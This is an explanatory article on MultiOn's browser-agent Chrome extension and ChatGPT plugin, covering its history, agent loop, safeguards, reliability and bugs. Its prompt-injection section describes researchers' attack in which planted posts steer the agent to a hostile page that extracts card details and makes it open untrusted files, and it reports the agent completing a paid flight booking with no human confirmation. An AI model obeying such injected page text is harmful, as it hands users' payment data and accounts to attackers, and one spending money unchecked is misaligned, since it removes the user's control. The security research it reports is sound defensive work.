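# MultiOn's consumer browser agent, Chrome extension and ChatGPT plugin

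## What was MultiOn's browser agent, and how did the public get it?

MultiOn was a browser agent, software that uses a language model to read web pages and to click, type and navigate toward a goal the user has stated. Div Garg and Omar Shaya, who met at Stanford University, founded a startup of the same name in 2023 to develop it. People mainly got the agent as an extension for Google's Chrome browser, a small add-on program that can read and change the pages a user opens. A user could type a request for dinner in plain English and watch the extension navigate a delivery site. In mid-2023, MultiOn was also available as a plugin for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Plugins, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, were outside services that ChatGPT could call during a conversation.

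When a page loads, the browser builds a tree called the Document Object Model (DOM), with an entry for each piece of text, button and form field. An extension can read this tree and trigger events in it. MultiOn could therefore give a language model a written description of the page and turn the model's answer into a click.

The other feature is the session, the logged-in state that a browser keeps for a website. An extension can act within a session without the password. In *The AI Copilot Revolution with Div Garg of MULTI·ON*, a July 2023 episode of his podcast, Nathan Labenz described asking MultiOn to add a colleague to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With other kinds of agent, he had got stuck at authentication, looking for a special access key. MultiOn went straight to the project page because he was already logged in.

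### A side project and its first videos

The product began as Garg's side project while he was a doctoral student, and he is the only source for its start date. He told Labenz in July 2023 that he had started "back in February". In early 2024 he told the newsletter Cerebral Valley that work began in January 2023, before GPT-4 and before AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two early programs that had a language model set and pursue its own tasks. He said he got the first version running by "basically hacking ChatGPT". Both months precede GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the discrepancy matters mainly because Garg gave the earlier date while arguing that MultiOn was "literally the first agent". That claim is wrong if it includes research, because OpenAI had tried to train a web agent some years before, as Labenz reminded him in January 2024 in *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg*.

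Amazon (2024), an investor through its Alexa Fund, dated the "concept" to March 2022. This fits Garg's dates if the idea came before the code. Garg drew on his background in physics for the name, which he modelled on particle names such as "muon" to describe a hypothetical particle present everywhere at once.

Garg promoted the agent with screen recordings on Twitter, and he told Cerebral Valley that they drew a million views "almost immediately". Flight booking and food ordering became the standard examples. E2B's *Book a flight or order a burger with MultiOn*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents, describes a demo video in which MultiOn ordered plane tickets through an ordinary Chrome browser, much as a person would. Labenz, who had seen a video billed as the world's first flight booked by an AI, pointed out to Garg that a confirmation code on the last page is good evidence that the agent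 has booked something. The code is less reliable for checking that the city, flight, seat and traveller number are what the user wanted.

Viewers could not tell how many attempts had preceded the published one, or whether Garg had helped between cuts. The number of attempts matters because Garg himself said in July 2023 that the agent might behave slightly differently each time if asked to do the same thing ten times. It is also unclear how the agent paid. When the travel-trade publication PhocusWire asked him in 2024 whether it could complete a booking including payment, he described a planned wallet that would hold a limited sum, perhaps run with the payments company Stripe. MultiOn was testing the wallet internally. A recording of a burger order raises similar doubts on a smaller scale, because it can show the basket and the order page but not the delivery.

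A tweet is easier to check, because the result is public, and here an outsider repeated the feat. The writer of Spark AI's *Meet the Next Gen of AI Agents that Automates Tasks Autonomously* began by having MultiOn post one unaided. The same tester then used it to:

- send an email and a Facebook message to a named friend
- reply to a particular tweet
- search for holiday rentals on set dates
- find a wedding venue and ask about its prices
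- schedule a car wash

E2B's catalogue entry has nearly the same list in the same order, so the two pages are probably not independent sources. Spark AI's longer list, which includes bill-paying and doctor's appointments, came from brainstorming rather than tests.

These first videos date from the first half of 2023. Spark AI credited the agent with a flight and a meal in a newsletter that promised readers a new guide for the first week of July, which places it in June 2023. Labenz mentions the flight video in his interview, which appeared on 13 July 2023, according to Wikipedia's draft article *Divyansh Garg*. Cerebral Valley's profile has MultiOn going viral later, "in late 2023", with flights, DoorDash orders and dinner reservations. The profile may refer to a second wave of attention, or may have taken its date from the company's January 2024 launch post, which described demos teased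 "in recent months". Garg's original Twitter posts would give the exact days, but no dated copies have turned up.

### The ChatGPT plugin

A language model can only produce text, so other software has to act on what it writes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement of 23 March, explained how outside developers could supply that software. A developer built an API, a set of web addresses that other programs can call for data or actions, and wrote a specification of the available calls. The developer also wrote a short manifest file with the plugin's name, a description for people and another for the model. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT added this documentation to the conversation, hidden from the user. If the user asked about hotels, the model could then write a call to a travel company's API and use the returned data in its reply.

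An API offers only the functions its owner has built into it, so most plugins connected to a single company's service. The first partners included Expedia, Kayak, OpenTable, Instacart and Slack. Zapier, which connects other companies' apps, was the main exception. Even within one service, the plugin usually didn't complete the purchase. Skift (2023) reported that the Expedia and Kayak plugins gave users current information and links for booking on those companies' own sites. Digital Trends found that, for orders and reservations in general, users still had to click through and finish the transaction themselves.

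MultiOn's plugin appears to have worked differently. In what E2B called "our understanding from the demo video", the user typed a request to ChatGPT, and a custom plugin passed it to code on the user's own computer. That code controlled the local copy of Chrome, where the agent carried out the task on whatever websites it needed. E2B added that the agent "probably" ran locally too. If this is right, ChatGPT needed only one connection, to an agent that could use the websites of an airline, a restaurant and a social network, rather than a separate connection to each. E2B called this a "Universal Function".

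The inference is plausible, but E2B's entry does not cover how an instruction from ChatGPT would have reached the user's browser. OpenAI had designed plugins to call "backend APIs", meaning programs on a company's servers, and was only exploring calls to software on the user's side. The instruction would therefore most likely have gone through a MultiOn server first.

MultiOn's agent also filled in and submitted forms, which went well beyond what OpenAI allowed its own web-browsing plugin to do. Citing security and safety, OpenAI restricted that plugin to GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page, which ruled out submitting forms and other "transactional" operations.

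Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins, its staff and outside collaborators attacked the system to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. They found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent or spam emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse information that users had sent them. Plugins could also carry out prompt injection, in which text from an outside source, such as a web page, makes the model follow someone else's instructions instead of the user's. OpenAI cited these findings when it chose to release plugins gradually, starting with a small number of developers and paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers.

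It is unknown how many people used MultiOn's ChatGPT plugin, and it may have been very few. Spark AI's June 2023 newsletter mentions in one sentence that, besides the extension, MultiOn "also has a ChatGPT plugin". No listing for it in OpenAI's plugin store has been found, so its release date and official wording are also unknown. The GitHub collection *chatgpt plugins*, which aims to hold the manifests of most or all plugins, has no entry for MultiOn. The collection may be incomplete, MultiOn may have withdrawn the plugin early, or the company may have built it for developers and demonstrations and never put it in the store.

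Installing a plugin from the store took several steps. HighwayofLife's *Awesome ChatGPT Plugins* told subscribers to turn on plugins under ChatGPT's beta settings, start a new chat, switch to GPT-4, open the store from a menu and press install. The store held 1,029 plugins by 23 January 2024, but that doesn't show how much people used them. In June 2023, *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), passed on a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that plugins had not yet shown product-market fit, meaning that they had not found a public that wanted them. Willison had not found a third-party plugin that he kept using either. He quoted the writer Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on the website, while people who don't will struggle to steer the model by chat. An agent that does the clicking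 helps the first group when the task is long, but it doesn't help people who don't know what they want.

By 5 May 2024 HighwayofLife had marked the list as a historical record, because OpenAI had "effectively replaced" plugins with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could configure for a purpose. MultiOn may also have moved from a plugin to a custom GPT. AI Chat Online's *MultiOn-AI browsing assistant* reproduces a custom GPT under the MultiOn name, with sample requests to read the day's calendar, draft a reply to a Gmail message and call an Uber to San Francisco airport. However, the site resells such tools, and it is unconfirmed who published the original or when.

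### From closed beta to open download

For most of its first year, the extension was in the Chrome Web Store but not open to everyone. MultiOn told testers to go first to its server on Discord, a group-chat service, and fill in a form there so that the company could authorise their email address. Until it did, the store page returned a 404 ("page not found") error. Once approved, users pressed "Add to Chrome" and created an account. Newcomers could then choose Step-by-step mode, and those who wanted MultiOn to run a whole task by itself could choose Auto mode.

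Garg told Labenz in July 2023 that the company could have opened the extension to everyone at once but had kept the group small to test the extension's safety. The company planned to launch at Stanford within a month and much more widely later. He thought non-technical people would be able to use the agent in about three months, around October, at least for simple tasks. In January 2024, Labenz described the agent as still in a private beta that was "gradually" admitting more people. Garg was then offering immediate access to anyone willing to try one long prompt, which had the agent read the user's last ten tweets, look for AI news on up to three sites and post no more than five tweets about what it found.

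MultiOn published its formal launch post the same month. The company named General Catalyst as lead investor, alongside the Amazon Alexa Fund, Samsung Next, Maven Ventures and individuals at OpenAI. The post showed the agent buying books on Amazon, booking a flight and sending a calendar invitation with a Zoom link. Much of the post is promotional. MultiOn promised a "dream travel itinerary in minutes", but Garg had told Labenz six months earlier that the agent was still far from being able to book a one-week trip to Italy. Amazon also gave the product space in its area at CES, the consumer-electronics fair in Las Vegas.

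Access widened soon afterwards. In the Cerebral Valley interview, Garg said that "any user" could download the extension from the Chrome, Microsoft Edge or Arc stores. He mentioned a free plan and a growing number of "pro" users, and the Chrome Web Store listing of July 2024 shows in-app purchases. The price is less certain, because Agentbrisk's *MultiOn*, a page in a directory of AI agents, puts consumer plans at around $20 a month but is unreliable on other points.

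All the user figures come from MultiOn. In its launch post, the company claimed a waiting list of tens of thousands. Cerebral Valley's profile reported more than 10,000 beta users and "thousands more" waiting, and Garg cited 400 percent growth in one month. He was considering raising money to serve more than 100,000 users within months.

The only outside figure is well below that ambition. Extension Auditor's *MultiOn*, a record made by a service that scans browser extensions, shows 9,000 users for the final version, released in December 2024. The company was counting people who had taken part in the beta, in any browser, while the store figure covers only Chrome. Even so, if the product had kept growing at the pace Garg described, the Chrome count should have been higher by the end of the year.

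### The last version and a new name

MultiOn kept updating the extension through 2024. The store carried version 0.10.41 in late July and the last version, 0.28.0, on 3 December. By August 2026, Extension Auditor listed the extension as removed from the store but gave no date or reason, so it is unclear whether MultiOn withdrew it or Google took it down.

By then MultiOn had apparently rebranded as AGI, Inc. and turned to agents for Android phones, according to Agentbrisk. A company announcement would be better evidence, since Agentbrisk also says the Chrome extension still worked in 2026, which does not fit its removal from the store. In July 2023, Labenz had introduced Garg as founder of "the AGI company Inc, also known as MultiOn". Garg said he had checked whether the name was available and was surprised that it was. He said the company was not using it at the time but might in the future.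 Garg still appeared as chief executive of MultiOn in *The Evolution of AI Agents*, a conversation with Labenz looking back on 2024, so any public name change came after that.

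## How did the extension carry out a task, and what guarded against mistakes?

MultiOn's agent worked in a loop. In each step, it read the current page, chose an action and carried it out. Outsiders could watch the clicks and a small chat panel where the agent wrote what it was about to do. Nearly everything else known about the loop comes from Garg, especially his July 2023 interview with Labenz. MultiOn kept much of its technology closed. Garg told Cerebral Valley that this was partly for fear that others would use it to build AI viruses or botnets.

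### One step

Garg listed three modules: one to describe the page, a planner to choose what to do, and one to carry out the choice. At first only the planner was a language model, and the other two ran mostly on hand-written rules. By July 2023, MultiOn was replacing those rules with models.

The first module compressed the page's DOM into a short text, because the DOM is huge on most commercial sites and little of it matters to any one task. Garg also described a version that combined the DOM with a screenshot and also produced text. He preferred text because his team could read it and see what information the planner had. The system could give each element an ID, which let the planner pick a button by its ID instead of working out where to move the cursor. Six months later, Garg told Labenz that screenshots alone were still not enough. A model might identify the right step, such as adding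 an item to a cart, but be unable to give the button's coordinates.

The planner in July 2023 was GPT-4, which Garg had found better at long-range planning than Claude or the open-source models he had tried. It received the user's request and the description of the page, wrote a short piece of reasoning and then chose an action. Labenz recognised this as the ReAct pattern (short for "reasoning and acting"), and Garg agreed that it was, "on a high level".

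*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts with an agent that alternates between observing and acting. The agent chooses each action based on its context, the record of everything it has observed and done. *ReAct* then expands the possible actions to include any piece of language, called a thought. A thought doesn't change the outside world or produce a new observation, but it is added to the context, so it can influence the next action, for example by splitting the goal into parts or noting that an attempt failed. On WebShop, a test of shopping through web pages, ReAct's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than that of earlier trained methods, although the model was given only one or two worked examples.

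It is disputed whether the thoughts cause the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the gains on AlfWorld, a text game, to how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected the results. This finding may not apply to the web, but if it does, an agent like MultiOn would do best on sites and tasks close to the examples its makers had given it.

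After choosing an action, the planner wrote it in what Garg called an action grammar, MultiOn's own restricted command language. A command might amount to "click element 12", though Garg did not give the syntax. Software checked the command and then translated it into browser events, the signals a page receives when someone clicks or types.

The model wrote commands from a small, fixed grammar instead of JavaScript, the programming language that web pages run. Software can check such a command before running it, for example by confirming that "click" is allowed and that element 12 exists. It is hard to tell in advance what an arbitrary JavaScript program will do, and it can do almost anything the page allows, including sending data elsewhere. Garg also said the grammar worked better than code across different websites, but he gave no figures.

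Then the loop began again. Garg said that AutoGPT and BabyAGI tended to drift from the original goal after a mistake and could not return to it. MultiOn addressed this partly with a line in the prompt telling the model never to give up and to get as close to the user's objective as it could. That instruction may keep an agent on its goal, but it is less useful when the agent keeps trying the same thing.

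### One click on GitHub

Labenz ran into this when adding his colleague on GitHub. The agent opened the project, found the team page, opened the form for adding a collaborator and searched for the colleague's username. The right person came up, but GitHub would not enable the invite button until someone clicked the name in the results. The agent did not click it and got stuck.

Labenz clicked the name himself. He did not have to explain anything or restart the task, because the agent read the page again at the next step and found that it could now send the invitation.

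Getting stuck in this way is a known weakness of the ReAct pattern. Yao and colleagues examined 50 of ReAct's wrong answers on a question-answering test and attributed 47 percent to faulty reasoning, a category that includes repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop. Faulty reasoning accounted for 16 percent of the wrong answers from a model that reasoned without acting.

Labenz could rescue the task because he and the agent shared a browser. The agent was already inside his GitHub account, and he was watching the same page, so he could make the missing click. Garg gave this as a reason for building an extension, since a confused agent could ask the user to log in or to solve a captcha, the puzzle sites use to keep out bots. Such requests became a formal part of the loop in MultiOn's *Documentation*, written later for developers. After every step, the agent returned a status showing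 whether it would continue, needed the user or was done.

Garg also thought the agent could learn from each time a user rescued it. In July 2023, MultiOn was building a recorder so that a user could demonstrate a task once or twice and the agent would learn the shortest way to do it. He expected people to watch the first two or three burger orders, then let the agent run in the background and notify them when it needed approval. A user who is no longer watching can still reject an order when asked to approve it, but will not notice if the agent stops one click short of finishing.

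### Knowing when to stop, and what the user wants

An agent also has to recognise when it has finished. In July 2023 the model decided this itself, and MultiOn was experimenting with a critic, a second model that would compare the agent's actions with the user's request. Garg said Voyager, a research agent that plays Minecraft, had a similar check. He called the approach "pretty reliable in practice".

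Labenz had asked the agent for the addresses of his three most-liked LinkedIn posts. It reached his feed but never returned any addresses, and he could not tell whether it had mistaken reaching the feed for success. A critic should catch that error, since the addresses are missing. Three addresses for the wrong posts would be harder to catch, because checking them means repeating much of the search. Garg accepted that an agent could book the wrong flight and judge the task a success. He thought a separate critic would help "a lot", particularly if it could object at each step instead of only at the end.

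A critic can check the agent only against what the user has asked for, and people leave a lot out. MultiOn therefore gave users a page for notes, where they could write their name, email address, seat preference or a standing instruction such as adding a Zoom link to every calendar invitation. The system stored the notes as embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find the passages relevant to a task. Garg also wanted the agent to learn from use, so that an address given for a burger order would later help it find a nearby barber. In *Beyond LLMs*, a Stanford CS25 lecture from about late 2023, he said that an agent that can spend money but has no information about its user's tastes can book the wrong flight for $1,000.

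By January 2024, Garg had found that models lost focus when a prompt contained too much, so MultiOn kept the average prompt to 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) or fewer. The agent could choose to save information to memory or retrieve it, just as it could click or type. This let it carry information through a long task without rereading all of it at every step.

Users could also teach the agent through "skills", plain-language instructions about the length of a note card. For example, a user might tell it to click on a drop-down menu instead of typing into it, or to behave like a recruiter on LinkedIn. Labenz was surprised that the instructions were so general, because in his experience GPT-4 already knew roughly how to book a flight but got lost in the details. Garg replied that the planner worked out the details each time. If a website changed its layout, the skill might still be correct,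 and if it wasn't, someone who couldn't program could rewrite it.

Garg planned a directory where people would share skills and the agent would pull in the best one for each site. The later documentation still listed a directory with voting and a marketplace under "community ideas", so the full version probably hadn't been built by then. Labenz imagined someone editing a popular skill so that, halfway through, it sent that person the user's money on Venmo, a payment app. Garg suggested locking skills or letting people change only their own. Either would protect a skill that people already trusted, but a dishonest author could still publish a harmful new one.

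### From GPT-4 to a mix of models

By July 2023, MultiOn had collected 50,000 samples of web interaction and was starting to fine-tune Falcon 40B, an open-source model, on them. Garg thought the company might soon move entirely to its own models.

By January 2024 MultiOn had partly moved from GPT-4 to fine-tuned open-source models, with GPT-4 still doing some of the work, "especially planning", as Garg told Labenz. MultiOn could swap models with small changes to the prompts, which it had written for GPT-4 before training its own models on the same format. Garg judged the company's models about as good as GPT-4 for everything but planning, and they were cheaper to run. Soon afterwards he called them "large action models" and told Cerebral Valley that they gave MultiOn control over speed and accuracy.

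### Asking before paying

The simplest safeguard was asking the user for confirmation. In July 2023, Garg said MultiOn could go as far as the checkout when booking a flight, show the user a screenshot of the flight, and wait for a yes before pressing the buy button. In early 2024, he told Cerebral Valley that the system would "usually" ask for verification before completing a task.

The company's best-known demonstration may have been an exception to the usual practice. Showing the flight video at Stanford CS25, Garg said that the agent had booked with "zero human interventions", using a credit card saved in his account. The booking came well before the planned wallet.

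When the agent does ask for confirmation, this is a good defence against booking the wrong flight, if the user reads the screenshot carefully. It offers less protection for actions that don't involve a payment. Garg described the confirmation mainly in terms of payments, but MultiOn's users were also sending emails, posts and legal documents.

Programmers could have even less of a pause before a purchase. An example in MultiOn's documentation buys a copy of *The Three-Body Problem* on Amazon with two commands, one to add the book to the cart and another to check out. A programmer can inspect the cart between the two commands, but the sample code doesn't include that check, so the second command serves as permission to spend the money.

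### Blocked sites and reversible mistakes

Garg thought people could use the agent before it was close to perfect. He told Labenz that a self-driving car can kill someone, whereas a consumer's browser agent might send a wrong message or make a slightly wrong purchase. The user can return the goods, cancel the order, or apologise and blame the agent, which Garg thought people would find funny. MultiOn blocked the agent from bank websites and others where errors would be more serious, and put off selling to businesses for the same reason.

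This argument is reasonable for a burger order but harder to apply to a Venmo payment, the case Labenz had raised a few minutes earlier. Such payments are difficult to undo, and Labenz doubted that Venmo had any procedure for a customer whose agent had sent the money. He was thinking of a malicious skill, but an honest mistake would be just as hard to reverse. Garg did not say whether payment apps were on the block list. Even if they were, the agent could still spend money at any shop that had the user's card on file, or email a confidential contract to the wrong person, which can't be undone once the recipient has read it.

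Garg admitted in July 2023 that MultiOn relied on the OpenAI budget running out to halt an agent that would not otherwise stop. MultiOn's later interface for programmers had a built-in limit of 20 steps, which the programmer could change.

### Checking an action before it runs

In July 2023 Garg said that the action grammar let MultiOn make sure that commands contained no malicious activity, privacy violation or prompt injection, because software checked each one before running it. Such a check can reject commands that are malformed or forbidden, or that click a button that doesn't exist, but it can't detect when a well-formed command makes the wrong purchase. For example, a command to buy a ticket to Venice, Florida, has the same form as one to buy a ticket to Venice, Italy.

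By January 2024, Garg was describing a further check, in which another model, perhaps GPT-4 again, would judge whether the agent's proposed actions were harmful and whether they were correct before the agent carried them out. This is much closer to what is needed, because a model can compare an action with the user's request.

How well this check works depends on what information the second model receives. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, explain why checking the agent's output alone is not enough. Typing a card number into a form is fine when the user is buying from a real shop and disastrous when the form belongs to a scammer, yet the output is the same. The checker therefore needs context, including the web page, but text on a hostile page can mislead the checker as well as the agent. Garg did not say how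 much of the page MultiOn's checker read.

### Prompt injection

Garg said in July 2023 that hidden instructions on websites worried him more than malicious skills did. By January 2024, MultiOn had trained classifier models to recognise such instructions, and he told Labenz that the company had not yet seen a real attack. That was only weak reassurance, because the product was still in private beta and had few users to attack.

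Garg recommended that developers in general use OpenAI's moderation tool and add a line or two to the prompt telling the model not to do harm. Labenz thought these measures were useful but easy to get around. A few months earlier, the moderation tool had failed to flag a test prompt he had written for tricking a target into revealing information. He also expected that websites would one day contain text addressed to MultiOn's agent that presented a demand for payment as one of the company's safety rules.

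In the same interview, Garg said that MultiOn had not built many guardrails yet "because we wanted to make it work first", but that it could quickly change the agent's behaviour on a given site if someone reported a problem. Not long afterwards, he told Cerebral Valley that the company had asked a security expert to attack MultiOn, that the expert had found "certain issues", and that the company had since been building safeguards against them. He did not identify the expert or the issues.

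The only independent test found of MultiOn's security was by Li and colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Maryland. They put posts on a site that agents tend to trust, and the posts led to a page the researchers controlled, which contained instructions to hand over private data or take some harmful action. They reported getting card details out of MultiOn and found that it reliably downloaded and opened an untrustworthy file. They called it powerful but "extremely vulnerable". These were early trials, and MultiOn's product went offline before the researchers could measure how often the attacks succeeded, so there is no failure rate to compare with the company's assurances. The classifiers did not stop these attacks, which were simple and required no knowledge of machine learning or MultiOn's internal workings.

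The researchers also considered MultiOn an ideal target for an attack that sends fraudulent emails in the user's name, but they could not test the attack before the shutdown. The extension worked inside a Gmail account that was already open, so an attacker would not have needed the password.

Li and colleagues recommended that agents visit only approved sites and ask the user before going anywhere new. This rule is stricter than MultiOn's list of blocked sites, and it would probably have stopped the attacks they describe, because those relied on sending the agent to an unfamiliar page. It would also have interrupted an agent whose appeal was that it could use any website. Later products have the same weakness. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four ways of extracting private information from Gmail through the assistant in Perplexity's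 browser, and Brave's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* calls the weakness unsolved for every AI browser that acts for its user.

### Private data

If an agent's model is trained on the email it handles, it may repeat one person's messages to another, a risk Garg illustrated with Gmail's sentence autocomplete. In January 2024 he told Labenz that MultiOn would not train directly on ordinary users' logged-in accounts and would rely mostly on public data, along with testers and volunteers. Six months earlier he had talked about collecting corrections from "a lot of our users" to fine-tune the model. The two statements are compatible if he counted the early users as testers, but he did not say whose browsing had produced the 50,000 samples.

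To answer an email, the agent would have had to send at least some of its text off the user's computer, regardless of any promise about training. GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's servers, and according to MultiOn's later documentation, the agent ran on the company's own servers even when it was controlling the user's local browser. In July 2023, Garg told users they could keep credit cards and passwords in their notes and guaranteed that everything stayed on their side. That may have been true of where MultiOn stored the notes. During a purchase, it could be true only if the extension filled in the card number itself without showing it to the planner, and Garg did not describe such a step.

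Li and colleagues warned that card details could stay in the agent's long-term memory, where users could not see them, well after the purchase. In the Chrome Web Store listing for the last version, from December 2024, MultiOn declared that the extension handled personally identifiable information, location and web history, and that it did not use the data for purposes unrelated to the extension's core functions. MultiOn did not list payment details, passwords or messages in the declaration.

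## How reliable was it, and what did its users say?

MultiOn did not publish a success rate for the consumer extension, and no independent one has turned up. The closest figure comes from Garg, who told Labenz in January 2024 that agents would go from 90 or 95 percent to nearly 100 if they could teach themselves new websites. He did not say which tasks he meant, or whether he was talking about MultiOn's agent or agents in general.

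A better-supported success rate of 95 percent comes from Agent Q, a 2024 MultiOn research project that trained a model to use the restaurant-booking site OpenTable. Before this training, the model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded a little over 60 percent of the time. The team had its agent try many routes through the site, then trained it to prefer those that had reached the goal.

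In November 2024 Labenz told Garg that he would still bet on himself in a race against MultiOn's agent, and asked why agents with scores like this did so much worse in practice. Garg answered that a benchmark is narrow, and that his team had trained the model separately for each test site, which it could not do for the whole internet. He did not say that the extension used the OpenTable model, so the 95 percent can't be taken as the product's success rate.

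### What the company claimed

In July 2023 Garg told Labenz that reliability and predictability were the main problems MultiOn was working on. He thought the agent was "mostly there with some rough edges" for a simple request, such as a flight to Venice from a given airport on a given date. He allowed three months to make it suitable for non-technical people, but the extension was still in private beta when that time had passed.

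By January 2024 he was recommending short tasks on a single website, like the items on a to-do list. He told Labenz that the agent could buy five books on Amazon or order the ingredients for spaghetti on Instacart. He often used it to send non-disclosure agreements. Tasks that involved several sites were harder because the agent had to carry information from one to the next. MultiOn was still working on requests such as finding the next event in a calendar and calling an Uber if the event was in person.

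The company did much of its testing by hand. Websites keep changing, which makes it difficult to build a lasting benchmark, and Garg's final test was whether the agent could really call an Uber or get a burger delivered. MultiOn also ran scenarios with a known right answer. For example, the agent might have to put a complicated DoorDash order in the cart, and a second model would compare the cart with the request. The company used the scores to choose between models, but Garg did not disclose them.

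MultiOn's claims about long tasks grew quickly. In its notes for version 0.9.0, probably from around the start of 2024, the company said its agent could handle tasks of "100+ steps without any looping". In early 2024 Garg told Cerebral Valley that the company had run the agent for 500 steps that week "without any issues". He didn't name the task, say how many other attempts had failed, or explain how anyone had checked the result.

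A step can also be very small. In his tweet-writing task, Labenz watched the agent scroll down his profile for more tweets, then scroll again, and each scroll apparently counted as a step. A mistaken scroll does little harm and is easy to redo. Six months earlier, Garg had said that GPT-4 could not handle complex reasoning over 20 or more steps. The agent could have completed 500 scrolls and clicks without overcoming that limit if few of them depended on a difficult earlier decision.

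### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of getting 20 steps right in a row. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths and error rates. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has published MultiOn's.

| Success at each step | All 5 steps succeed | All 20 succeed | All 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
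| 90% | 59% | 12% | almost never |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

An agent would need to get each step right about 99.86 percent of the time to have an even chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake. MultiOn's 500-step run would therefore be impressive if it was typical, but one good run can't show that it was typical.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Both assumptions are too simple. An agent that noticed and repaired half of its mistakes would complete the 20-step task about 60 percent of the time instead of 36. Errors can also repeat, since an agent that can't find a particular button will probably fail on the next attempt too. Errors like that make some websites nearly impossible for the agent and barely affect others, a difference that can't be seen in an average.

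Still, the calculation helps explain why Garg steered people toward short errands. Labenz said in November 2024 that the first wave of agents made too many errors, even on mundane steps, to complete long sequences very often. The pattern continued after MultiOn's extension ended. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested six other web agents, and their average success fell as the tasks got harder.

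### A friendly tester

Labenz described his use of MultiOn in more detail than any other outsider. He received subsidised early access, interviewed Garg three times and called the agent "really fun to use". Because he was well disposed to MultiOn, his reports of failure are more persuasive than his praise.

Labenz described two tests to Garg in July 2023, and neither succeeded unaided. The agent added his colleague on GitHub only after Labenz made a click it had missed, and it gave no answer when he asked for his three most-liked LinkedIn posts. Two examples from a conversation don't establish a failure rate, but both were tasks on a single website, the kind Garg would later recommend.

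The tweet-writing task of January 2024 went better. "Broadly, it did work," Labenz said, though he considered the tweet below his usual standard. It reached 5,000 people, and none of them questioned where it came from. However, Garg had suggested the prompt and presumably chose one he expected to work. The task also had far more right answers than booking a flight does, because many different tweets about AI news would have counted as a success.

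In the same interview, Labenz said that people who tried products like MultiOn did not know what to ask for. The agent could search Google when told to, but users could do that themselves, and it typically failed at complicated tasks with several branches. The useful requests were somewhere in between, and Garg admitted that it was hard to guide users to them while the agent's abilities kept changing.

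Labenz had also been too optimistic. In March and April 2023 he predicted that agents would start to work by the end of the year, and in January 2024 he conceded that this "obviously has not quite happened". He attributed part of the delay to OpenAI, which showed GPT-4's ability to read images in March 2023 but released it later than he expected.

By November 2024 he found the progress "pretty obvious", but said the system was still "not a viable substitute for a human assistant". This time he tested a mobile app in development, so his results are only indirect evidence about the extension. He asked for tickets to two American football games that week. The agent interpreted the request correctly and searched the right sites, but a couple of times it reported trouble finding tickets that were plainly on the screen.

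Labenz suspected that the ticket companies' defences against bots were partly to blame. Garg said that the agent's representation of a page differs from what a person sees, and that complex JavaScript or a page embedded in another can hide things from it. He said prototypes might have such gaps but that the company had made its main products "very robust". When Labenz tried to shop for Thanksgiving dinner on Instacart, he had to give the agent an email address and then a confirmation code. It used both correctly, but he did not say whether it finished the order.

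### Crashes, endless waits and lost skills

An agent that chooses every action correctly can still fail if the extension it runs in breaks. The best evidence of such faults is MultiOn's public changelog. Although the company had an interest in presenting each fix as an improvement, it had little reason to invent the bugs it listed.

The entries have no dates. However, the Chrome Web Store listing shows that version 0.10.27 came out on 8 May 2024, and version 0.10.41 was in the store by late July. The fixes between those versions therefore belong to a period of less than three months, when anyone could download the extension:

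- In 0.10.32, MultiOn fixed a fault that left people waiting indefinitely after sending a prompt from its beta page.
- In 0.10.33, it fixed the saving of users' skills and pop-ups that did not display properly.
- In 0.10.34, it dealt with "multiple session and sign-in issues" and a problem retrieving user profiles.
- In 0.10.37, it fixed several causes of crashes.

"Teach Me", the feature for showing the agent how to do a task, was especially troublesome. MultiOn removed it from the pop-up in version 0.10.4, then fixed it in 0.10.34 and again two versions later. The session faults also matter because the extension relied on the user's existing logins. It is unclear from the notes whether they affected logins on other websites or only the connection to MultiOn.

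Earlier versions had similar problems. Version 0.9.0 fixed a crash caused by running too many tasks, and version 0.9.8 fixed a failure to connect to MultiOn's server. None of the entries shows how many people a bug affected or how often it occurred. MultiOn added a system for rating completed tasks in 0.9.4 and a "Report a Bug" button in 0.9.8, but it did not publish the results of either.

### Cost and speed

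Version 0.9.1 introduced a daily limit on searches per user. MultiOn gave no reason, but the cost of running the agent is a likely one. In January 2024 Garg told Labenz that each step cost the company at most 10 cents. A simple task took fewer than 20 steps and a research task perhaps 100, which would have cost up to $10.

Cheaper models could cut the cost to two or three cents a step, or $2 to $3 for 100 steps. Garg said this was what MultiOn paid to host its own models. Labenz thought the 10-cent limit looked like GPT-4 pricing, since a 5,000-token prompt cost about five cents before any output. Garg said that serving millions of consumers on GPT-4 would be too expensive, and he hoped to save more by storing and reusing work the agent had already done.

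Failed attempts raise the cost of each completed errand. At three cents a step, a 20-step errand costs 60 cents. If the agent completes it 36 percent of the time and the user starts again after each failure, the average cost per success is about $1.67. If consumers did pay around $20 a month, as the directory Agentbrisk reported, that would cover about 12 successful errands.

Labenz said that, in Garg's place, he would have pursued the highest success rate and ignored cost and delay. Garg replied that he wanted "a product, not research". He wanted the agent to work at least ten times as fast as a person. He admitted that it was still slow, but gave no timings. He argued that speed and accuracy could improve together, because a shorter description of the page helps with both. Speed was of limited use until people could trust the agent to work alone, since someone who has to watch every click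 saves little time.

### Reviews and ratings

The published reviews are mostly favourable and give little detail. Spark AI's writer said in mid-2023 that the agent completed tasks "seamlessly". The writer listed only successes and did not say how many tasks were attempted, but promised "unvarnished feedback" on later experiments.
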